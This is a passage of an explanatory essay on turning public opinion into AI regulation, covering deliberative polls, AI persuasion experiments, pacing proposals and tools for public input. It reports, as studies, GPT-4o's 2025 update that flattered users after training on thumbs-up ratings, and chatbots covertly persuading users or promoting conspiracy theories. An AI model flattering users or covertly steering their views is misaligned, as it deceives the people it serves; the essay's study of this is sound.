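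Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to workers' views on policy, whether it gave them the good task or the bad one. They had noticed who their boss was, since those under the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort. The comments did change opinions. Compared with workers who read about fashion, those who read hopeful comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to increase enforcement against illegal building, and those who read gloomy ones were 8 points less likely. Hopeful comments also persuaded people who had been sceptical. Opinions on using AI for parole hardly changed.

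The algorithm assigned each worker just one short task, and only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT at the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about people who have been managed by software for years. But it does suggest that people don't automatically turn their own experience of AI into opinions about policy. Legislators shouldn't assume that frequent users of AI are well informed about regulation.

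In the earlier poll on refugees, welfare and parole, support for AI rose as people learned more. In the experiment, learning raised or lowered support depending on which comments people read, so the rise in the poll may have depended on what its briefing and experts emphasised.

### Where informing becomes persuading

If eight comments can move opinion in either direction, whoever picks them has some power to persuade. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. This distinction rules out lies in a briefing, but it is less helpful with a one-sided selection of true facts, because readers can't inspect what the writer left out.

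Persuasion can also work by informing. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with debating champions, professional canvassers and other skilled persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, apparently because they could supply more information more quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length.

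People can't always tell when they are learning something true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbots could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people rated those promoting the theory as more informative than those arguing against it. High participant ratings, such as those Stanford reported for Meta's 2023 forum, are therefore poor evidence that a briefing was accurate or balanced. Costello and colleagues also found that instructing the chatbot to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. A fact-checker would be similarly useful for a briefing, but would not catch omissions.

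Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, proposed deliberative polls as a standard for telling good influence from bad. They took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects including chatbots, energy and taxes. A sample of 4,088 Americans rated some of the proposals, talked to one of six AI models and then rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed the proposals with the model, and the rest, as a control, discussed travel. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after conversations about them, but not after conversations about travel.

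Hewitt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' influence was broadly beneficial. It is some evidence, but the models and the polls' experts may have drawn on the same published arguments. If those arguments were slanted, both would have pushed people in the same wrong direction, and this would have registered as a success on the benchmark. The six models came from six companies and had very similar effects, which shared sources could also explain. Hewitt and colleagues accept that no briefing is completely free of bias, and that a chatbot could sometimes influence people for the better where its effects differ from those of the polls.

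On a scale from 0 to 10, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but did not change significantly after the chatbot conversations (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear. Another possible explanation is that people moderate their views when they have to explain them to someone from the other party. In either case, a company that replaced a deliberative poll with thousands of private chatbot conversations would probably lose part of the poll's value.

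A chatbot designed to persuade can have a much larger effect, but only if people spend time on the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave a chatbot they had built to 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began to argue subtly against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this for eight weeks, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot throughout, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

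| | Shift towards the chatbot's side (standard deviations) | Equivalent shift in a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. Even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, 40% of the people in this group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned a basic income. If those people were unaffected, the average shift among the rest was about 0.057 (0.034 / 0.6), still about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

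Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracy, because few users would choose to have the persuasive conversation. But people in a deliberative poll do spend hours on a topic they might never have raised, so a slanted briefing could have much more effect there than a slanted chatbot has in ordinary use. The open conversation also moved supporters of a basic income away from it and opponents towards it, so changing one's mind after hearing arguments does not by itself make the new opinion the informed one. Each group had heard a case against its own view without hearing the two sides answer each other.

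### Who chooses the facts and the questions

For the forum on AI agents, people from universities and civil society groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing for balance and accuracy, and some also answered participants' questions. This is a sensible protection, especially since Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash helped organise the forum and have an interest in people using agents.

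Outside reviewers can correct a briefing but may have no say over the agenda. Meta lists the guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them, which are useful questions for a company designing a product. A trade union might have asked whether employers should be allowed to replace staff with agents, and a regulator might have asked whether agents need a licence. Even with a fair briefing, participants could have answered Meta's questions carefully without addressing either issue.

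Such sponsorship is common. Malkin and Alnemr's *Big tech driven deliberative projects* examines projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Meta has used the method several times. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) covers its October 2024 forum, where participants discussed how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", a phrase that makes personalisation sound like a benefit.

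None of this makes the results false, and companies have a practical reason to want honest answers because they lose money on products that people reject. But for a legislator, these forums are good evidence of how people want agents to behave and much weaker evidence of whether they want the law to restrict agents. Organisers could check for slant by having a supporter and an opponent of regulation each write a briefing, then randomly assigning half the participants to read each one. If both halves reached similar conclusions, who wrote the briefing would matter less.

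### Whether informed opinions last

The final survey in the Stanford polls comes after the last session with the experts, when the arguments are fresh. Studies of other kinds of learning suggest that part of a change in opinion can last for at least a few weeks. In a separate test by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that spoke favourably about social media moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later, about 60% of the original effect. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. But in Battiston's experiment with fictitious politicians, the effects on policy opinions had gone after about two months.

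How much this matters depends on how a legislator uses the result. A careful judgement about whether a licensing law is wise is still useful to her after participants have forgotten the details, much as a jury's verdict is. But an opinion that lasts three weeks is little help in predicting whether voters will support her in a year.

### An informed few and an uninformed majority

Suppose 60% of the public supports a ban on AI in hiring, but after a deliberative poll 60% of participants oppose it. Fishkin's supporters would say the participants' view is the better guide, because random selection made them resemble the public and they have since learned more about the issue. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that this learning makes them unlike the public. In her view, a government that simply adopted their conclusion would be asking everyone else to defer blindly to people they didn't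 choose and whose reasons they may not share.

The sample may also be less representative than it looks, since people who agree to spend hours discussing AI could differ from those who don't. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a national poll that first surveyed 1,068 people. Only 570 were in the discussion and control groups, and 271 completed the survey after deliberating. Researchers can check whether participants match the population in age, education and initial opinions, but it is harder to check whether they are unusually patient or open to persuasion.

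Lafont's objection is strong when a government treats the participants' conclusion as a decision, but weaker when the government treats it as a reason to reconsider. If the participants turned against the hiring ban because they learned that human recruiters were more biased than the software, the legislator can share that evidence with the public and see whether others change their minds too. Some may accept the evidence and still support the ban because they think a person should make decisions about people's livelihoods. They disagree with the participants about how much fairness and human judgement matter, and a better briefing wouldn't necessarily change that.

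## Turning an opinion into a rule

Even when an informed sample and the wider public agree, a legislator still has to choose what a law should target. The 64% of Americans who told AP-NORC that AI is developing too quickly were describing a problem, and many different targets would fit their answer.

### What a rule has to fix

A rule about the speed of AI has to settle at least seven things that "too quickly" leaves open.

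1. Which systems it covers, such as all chatbots, only the most powerful models, or the buildings they run in.
2. The threshold at which it applies, in a unit someone can measure.
3. The instrument, such as a ban, a licence, a cap or a waiting period.
4. How long it lasts and what ends it.
5. Who decides borderline cases and can change the terms.
6. Who pays for the delay, and for any harm that happens anyway.
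7. How anyone will check whether it worked.

These choices determine whom the rule helps. Ruth might say AI is developing too fast because her office gets new software before anyone has learned the old version. Her neighbour might say the same because he fears that nobody will be able to control the next models. Requiring a licence for the most powerful models could reassure him without helping her.

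Specialists also define their own terms differently. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, defined pacing as controlling when companies in a given jurisdiction develop AI above a specified level of capability. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that "no one knows what that means" and offered his own version, that society should be able to slow AI down when its institutions can't keep up. A law that delayed a dangerous model by a year, without anyone using the year to prepare, would be a success under the first definition but not the second.

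### Three rules that fit one opinion

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. If each model speeds up work on its successor, a process called recursive self-improvement, progress could become too fast for anyone to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a speed limit on this process as one of five principles for legislation. Under his proposal, a company with a much more capable new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones.

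*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting how companies use their computing power. Larsen and Dean work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Companies would report how they use their computing power, an independent auditor would verify the reports, and no more than 15% of that power could go to making AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company currently uses 64% for this.

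Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wrote the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would ban the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI's dangers. The ban has a threshold of 20 megawatts, according to Oladimeji's *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders unveil AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill is separate from Sanders's bill with Greg Casar to pause AI itself. Leading House Democrats also called for a national moratorium in November, according to *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026).

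The table compares the three rules. Its last two rows follow from how each rule would work.

| | Waiting period | Computing cap | Data-centre moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | New frontier models, inside the company | All of a company's computing | New AI data centres |
| Threshold | "Significantly greater" capabilities | 15% of computing | 20 megawatts |
| Instrument | Ban on using the model to improve later ones | Cap with audited reports | Ban on construction and upgrades |
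| Duration | Perhaps 60–90 days per model | Until a more durable policy replaces it | Until a new law expressly ends it |
| Who decides | An agency, which can lengthen the wait | Companies classify their work and an auditor checks | Congress |
| Who pays | AI companies, through slower research | AI companies, though they can sell the freed computing | Builders, and towns that wanted the tax revenue |
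| Check | Did anyone use the model too early? | Did the share stay under 15%? | Did construction stop? |

Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could support any of these, but each would slow different things by a different amount. The wait alone wouldn't stop a company from selling its new model on the first day, so Ruth's office might notice nothing for months. The moratorium might hardly delay the next few models, because existing data centres would keep running and a company could devote more of them to research. It would probably matter more later, as companies ran short of computing power.

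Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These delays are longer than a single wait because each new model has to wait in turn, but the waits don't add up in full because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so the similarity between their figures and Lifland's isn't independent confirmation. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that their cap would gain a year.

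Companies could also evade the thresholds. A company could improve a model through ten small updates and argue that none of them made it "significantly" more capable. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't sharply define research that makes AI more capable, and Leicht thinks limits of this kind are fairly easy to game. A cap on research's share of computing would also still let the amount grow. A company that had to cut that share from 64% to 15% could return to the original amount of research computing once its total computing had grown about 4.3 times (64/15).

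Measuring success is no easier, because whether a step worked depends on which goal the regulator had in mind. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using its own new models for such research, and that it has delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. Although the second step is longer, Lifland estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because other research continues. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, it would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and of office work by about four. But Amodei says the six-week delay was meant to improve security, and that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

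People also disagree about who should decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to an earlier essay by Amodei, asking whether the industry should regulate itself at all and pointing out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The November proposal partly answers this by letting an agency lengthen the wait. On liability, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they have complied with the new law. Another legislator could keep the 60-day wait but drop the liability, and most poll questions about speed wouldn't distinguish between the two laws.

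Some people who share Amodei's worry reject any rule that slows AI development without stopping it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the driver needs to stop rather than slow down. He supposes that six more generations of models would lead to a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then add only 84 days, even if each one stopped all progress. Lifland also wants a pause, followed by an attempt to reach an international deal. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. Yet all three would probably give a pollster the same answer if asked whether AI was developing too fast.

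### One word, several demands

People can also use the same word for different demands. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 answers from an existing survey of people in 75 countries. Each person had written a few sentences telling an AI model how it should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common value, appearing in 49% of answers. The next most common, a group that included being helpful and friendly, appeared in 23%.

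A company that wanted to prioritize truthfulness in its chatbot would still have to decide what that meant. Most people who asked for truth used only words such as "factual" or "accurate", and those who explained themselves wanted different things. Some wanted all sides, so that they could make up their own minds. Others wanted reliable sources, expert consensus or peer-reviewed science. A few wanted the AI to ignore political correctness and give them knowledge even if it was unpopular.

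One respondent wanted worldviews represented "with equal weight", while another preferred facts that groups of experts agreed on. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call these definitions "potentially incompatible", and the qualification is fair. If most doctors think a drug is safe and a few don't, a chatbot can report the consensus, cite it and mention the dissent. But it still has to decide how much space to give the dissenters, so it can't satisfy everyone.

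People disagreed openly on some subjects. About 15% mentioned whether AI should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't and the rest were mixed. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often because they saw them as censorship. Many respondents also attached conditions, for example that the AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A designer could turn that condition into a setting, but a company that only offers people a choice of two answers would never learn of it.

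The percentages are less reliable than the finding that people meant different things. The respondents were English-speaking online workers, and few were from Africa, Asia or South America. Two people independently classified a sample of the answers and agreed only moderately (0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The 51% who didn't mention truth may have taken it for granted.

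### From public votes to a chatbot's constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried to use public input to train a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the result. Anthropic already trained its models with a *constitution*, a list of written principles. In this method, a model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that follows a principle better, and the company trains on those choices. The project replaced the company's list with one from the public.

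| Step | What happened | What staff had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | About 1,000 Americans took part, chosen to resemble the adult population | Which country to ask, and which traits to match |
| Statements | People saw 21 starting statements and added over 1,100 of their own | What the starting statements said, and which new ones to remove |
| Votes | People cast about 38,000 votes to agree, disagree or pass | Which measure of agreement to use |
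| Selection | Statements with broad support went forward | How much support was enough |
| Drafting | Staff merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions | Which statements meant the same thing |
| Training | Anthropic trained one model on the public list and another on its own | Which questions to train on |
| Testing | Researchers compared the two models | What counted as better |

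The project used Polis, a website that groups voters with similar views. Polis scores each statement by essentially multiplying the share who agree in one group by the share who agree in the other, which favours statements that both groups accept. A statement with 75% support in each group scores 0.56 (0.75 × 0.75). A statement with 99% support in one group and 51% in the other scores only 0.50, even though its overall support is also 75% if the groups are the same size.

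This protects a minority group from a majority, but it also removes the conflicts that value pluralists care about most. The list omitted statements that put the common good above individual liberty, or the reverse. Users still ask the chatbot about such conflicts, and its answers then depend on its other training.

Merging statements can reduce a value's influence on training. In the original version of Anthropic's method, the program draws one principle at random for each comparison, so a value that appears in five principles has more influence than a value that appears in one. Rewording matters too. One public principle favoured balanced, objective answers that reflect all sides, which would please some of the people who asked for truthfulness in the 75-country survey and annoy those who wanted expert consensus.

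The public list and Anthropic's own shared about half their ideas. The model trained on the public list showed less bias on a test covering nine characteristics, such as age and religion, and did about as well as the one trained on Anthropic's list in language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it was more likely to reframe the question positively than to refuse. But the lower bias might have come from how staff worded the principles, not from the public's values, and a low bias score doesn't show that the participants would have seen the model's answers as what they had asked for.

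### Which preferences OpenAI declined

OpenAI started from its own Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. It then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec and looked for disagreements between the model's rankings and the participants'.

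The participants largely agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes, mostly to make existing principles clearer. It rejected a request for political content tailored to particular people, because campaigns could use it to target voters on a large scale. It postponed a request to allow erotica for consenting adults, saying it agreed in principle but needed to do more research and product work first.

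The reason for refusing tailored political content is serious. A participant comparing a few answers sees one helpful message to one voter, but a campaign could send ten million. Like Ruth's billing tool, the feature could be good for each user but bad for everyone together. But the participants didn't get to weigh that argument and vote again. OpenAI's staff had also chosen the questions, relied on a model to interpret the Spec, and decided which disagreements deserved new wording. Many general principles can fit the same ranking of four answers, even when people explain their choices.

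In both projects, the company made the final decision. OpenAI's refusals were at least easy to see, because it gave reasons that outsiders could dispute. In the Anthropic project, a divisive statement could drop out because of its score, without anyone having to defend excluding it.

### When approval becomes the goal

A rule also needs a measure of success, and the obvious one for a chatbot is whether people like its answers. But under *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a goal. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing in 1975 about monetary policy, where patterns in economic data tended to break down once governments relied on them for control.

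In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, using a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the new signal had probably weakened another one that had kept flattery in check. Early tests had shown that users liked the update, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that something was off.

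Before the update, a thumbs-up was a reasonable sign of a good answer, because the model hadn't been trained heavily to get one. Training then rewarded answers that users approved of, and praising users is an easy way to get their approval. If a chatbot tells Ruth that her letter to the insurer is excellent, she may give it a thumbs-up and find out a month later that the insurer has rejected her claim. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the incident can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

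Users can also approve of answers containing mistakes they don't notice. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations from their survey and found 12 answers with factual claims. Nine of those answers contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a company that trained its model on those choices would have made it less truthful while following its users' preferences.

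Regulators can make the same mistake. An agency that judged a pacing law by the share of people who feel AI is under control could make the law look successful by advertising. The 15% cap would give companies a reason to relabel research as customer service, which would make the reported research share a less accurate measure of how much research they do. An auditor can make relabeling harder, but only by checking more than the reported share.

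### Whether polls are a mandate

Some campaigners think the public has already told lawmakers what to do about AI. In *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen collects dozens of polls and concludes that lawmakers who side with the industry are going against public opinion. The collection is good evidence that most voters want AI regulated, because it covers many pollsters over several years and repeatedly finds majorities in both parties. Some of the questions were specific. In one poll, 73% supported making companies get a government board's approval before they release advanced models, and only 7% wanted no regulation.

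Public Citizen says that voters in both parties overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment. The polls it cites don't support this. In one, 80% favoured a careful approach to developing AI, which is not opposition to developing it. In another, 66% thought development should slow down, while 76% thought people needed to keep up with it. The polls also differ on who should regulate AI. In 2023, 56% said they would support a federal agency, but in 2025 likely voters trusted the states over the federal government by more than three to one. A federal bill's sponsor and its opponents in the states could therefore both cite Public Citizen's document.

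John Nelson, who studies innovation policy, doubts that polls alone are enough to turn opinions into rules, and calls their role "crucial but limited" in *What Do We Want From AI?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He argues that opinions about a new technology can change quickly as people learn about it, while the values behind them last longer. These *public values* are goals that almost everyone in a society endorses, even if they disagree about how to reach them. In a survey of more than 2,000 Americans by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman, over 90% supported free speech, equal access to civil rights and physical safety, and over 80% supported privacy. Nelson wants people to discuss what such values require of AI, and he wants states to try different laws and learn from the results.

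Bozeman found these values with a survey, and Nelson accepts that pollsters can ask about values. His main complaint is that answering a poll doesn't help people understand the technology or each other. He also acknowledges a difficulty with his own proposal, which is that everyone supports fairness but people disagree when they have to say what it means. Moving from "AI is too fast" to "public safety" would give a legislator a more durable aim, but it would help her even less to choose between a 60-day wait and a data-centre ban.

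The philosopher Thomas Christiano has defended a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims, and officials and experts work out the means. This division suits some choices in a pacing law very well. Hardly anyone has a considered view on whether a waiting period should last 60 or 90 days, so a poll would mostly collect answers from people with no real opinion. The public could still set limits, for example by insisting that no company may judge its own compliance.

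But the choice of means isn't neutral. The waiting period mostly burdens AI companies, while the moratorium also takes construction work and tax revenue from towns that wanted them. An official who chose the moratorium because it was easier to enforce would also be deciding who should bear the burden of caution, and people who agree that AI is moving too fast may strongly disagree about that. She could reduce the problem by publishing the options, showing who would lose what under each, and asking the public about them before she picks the number of days.

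## Designing public participation when values conflict

An official who asks the public which group should bear the burden of caution will get conflicting answers. Some organisers of public participation respond to such conflict by looking for statements that nearly everyone accepts, while others report each view in proportion to its support. Google DeepMind has tested AI agents that argue on people's behalf, and several universities and politicians favour citizens' assemblies. Under any method, somebody has to decide how much power the result will have.

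### Searching for common ground

Polis, the website that Anthropic used for its public constitution, favours statements that appeal to groups with different views. Researchers call this *bridging-based ranking*. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) gives another example, the Community Notes feature on the social media platform X, which shows a reader's note on a post only if people on both sides of politics rate the note helpful.

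Polis measures how well a statement bridges groups by multiplying the groups' levels of support for it. *Community by Design* (2025) calls this measure "largely ad hoc". An alternative, *max-min agreement*, ranks each statement by its support in the group that likes it least. The two measures can rank the same statements differently, as in this invented example.

| Statement | Group 1 | Group 2 | Product | Minimum |
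|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label political adverts made with AI | 90% | 60% | 0.54 | 60% |
| Tell job applicants when AI evaluates them | 70% | 70% | 0.49 | 70% |

Polis would rank the labels first because Group 1 supports them so strongly, while max-min agreement would rank disclosure first because Group 2 prefers it. An organiser who picks a formula therefore decides whether strong support in one group can make up for doubts in another.

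*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) used max-min agreement to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. Americans read about a topic, gave their opinions and voted on each other's answers. GPT-4 turned the most widely accepted answers into draft clauses, which experts and a second group of Americans helped to revise before a final vote. Each run took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost about $10,000. The guidelines won 75% to 81% support overall, and at least 70% in every demographic group checked. That is impressive for the price, but the organisers chose which clauses to keep and found the experts through their own networks. The final vote was also on a single text, so it can't show whether people would have preferred another.

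The *Habermas Machine*, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024, writes new statements instead of choosing among existing ones. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that legitimate decisions depend on open argument. Each member of a group first writes an opinion. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), a language model then drafts 16 statements for the whole group, and the system predicts how each member would rank them and keeps the winner of this simulated election. It does this four times, and the real members rank the four winners. They can then criticise the top-ranked statement, and the system revises it.

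The experiments took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Opinions converged more in groups that used the system than in groups that talked without a mediator. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The margin is fairly narrow, but a machine can mediate for thousands of groups at once.

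Critics suspect that such statements win agreement by being vague. Ruth and her neighbour could both accept "AI companies should act responsibly" and still want different laws. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They count a policy as ambiguous if readers disagree about what it permits. If a share *x* of readers think it permits a particular act, the policy scores 4*x*(1 − *x*) for that act. The score is 1 when readers split evenly, 0.36 when they split 90–10, and 0 when they all agree. They average the scores over many borderline cases.

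Dong and colleagues expected vaguer statements to win broader support, but they found no such relationship in two large public discussions. Vague wording seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. The evidence is preliminary, because language models generated the cases and were used in place of human readers, and the researchers compared the models' scores with human ones on only one subject. A system that searches for the draft most people will agree with might still learn to write vaguely, even if vagueness doesn't help on average.

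The danger to minorities is better established. The Habermas Machine chooses between drafts with the Schulze rule, a voting method that follows the majority. Minority opinions did influence its statements on average, but Chooi and colleagues point out that this isn't guaranteed in any particular group. Suppose the model produces 99 neutral drafts and one that insults a minority. The insulting draft wins if 51% of the group prefer it to every neutral one.

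Chooi and colleagues propose a rule that gives every group veto power in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the participants can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the possible drafts to it. In the example, the insulted minority prefers 99% of the drafts to the insult, so it can block it if it makes up more than 1% of the participants. This protection depends on who sets up the model. If the model wrote 99 insults and one neutral draft, the minority would need more than 99% of the participants to block an insult. The researchers acknowledge that all sides must find the source of the drafts acceptable.

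*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a philosophical objection from Volpe, a critic who argues that Habermas himself never thought discussion should aim at consensus. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) proposes the more modest aim of common ground, which it defines as what people will accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. Once a group knows what it can take for granted, it can see more clearly where it disagrees, and then vote or negotiate. For example, if Ruth's town agreed that a data centre must pay for its own power lines, it could hold its vote on the question that still divided people.

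### Representing differences in proportion

Generative social choice produces a short list of statements that may contradict each other. People describe their views in their own words, and a language model then drafts statements and predicts how well each one would represent each person. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proves that this method cannot completely ignore a large group with a shared view.

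Suppose the list has *k* statements for *n* people. The method matches each statement to about *n*/*k* people. Whenever all members of a group of at least *n*/*k* people would rate some possible statement at or above a given level, the method guarantees that at least one of them is matched to a statement she rates at that level or higher.

With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. If 20 people want to ban AI in hiring and would all give top marks to a statement that called for a ban, at least one of them must get a statement they like just as much. A group of ten with the same view would have no such guarantee.

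Matching statements to equal shares of people also prevents a misleading summary. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives an example in which nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. A summary with one sentence for each side would look like an even split. The paper's version of the method, which limits the total length of the list, would give nine-tenths of the space to the majority's opinion.

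Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy, where common ground is scarce. They collected opinions from 100 Americans and produced five statements. They then matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of the statements, and 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one person felt less than "well" represented. The formal guarantee assumes that the language model drafts and predicts perfectly, which no model does, but Boehmer and colleagues proved a weaker version that allows for errors.

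A legislator who receives five conflicting statements still has to write one law. But she can see from the list which views the law will go against and roughly how many people hold them, information that a single agreed statement can leave out.

### Sending an AI agent instead

People who use any of these systems still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI mediators reduce work for the organisers but not for the participants. It therefore has AI representatives deliberate on the participants' behalf. Google DeepMind tested the same idea in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026).

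In this system, an AI agent interviews a person about a policy and then represents that person in a written discussion with other agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and a separate agent drafts the policy and revises it as the discussion continues.

The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, in which language models also played the people. The agents had some good ideas, such as protecting agents that report other agents' misconduct, much as the law protects human whistleblowers. But every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents had already agreed. The simulated people were also easily satisfied. An agent can easily add another sentence to a policy statement, so it rarely has to give anything up.

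Anthis and colleagues therefore made the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so more money for one meant less for the others. For privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data. The discussions then produced more varied results.

They used this task in 5,947 discussions with simulated people to measure what gives an agent influence. Influence meant how close the final budget was to the one the person wanted. Suppose Ruth wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gives 25 to each priority. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80 out of 100.

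Agents gained influence when the people they represented told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Asking for specific percentages also helped, though exaggerated requests helped less than honest ones. Agents that spoke later had more influence. Compared with agents on other models, those on Claude Opus 5 had more influence and those on Mistral Large had less. Whether an agent relied on logic or personal stories made no detectable difference. A public body that used such agents would therefore give more say to people who had a better model or told their agent to be less cooperative, even if everyone had one agent.

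In the last experiment, 746 Americans each tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent represented them. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single model.

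Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher people rated the other two processes than the single model. The other two percentages can be calculated from these figures.

| Measure | Agent | Taking part directly | Share of gap closed |
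|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The 68% figure is therefore the most favourable of three measures of satisfaction. The result on fairness is stronger because the remaining difference between sending an agent and taking part was small enough to be due to chance.

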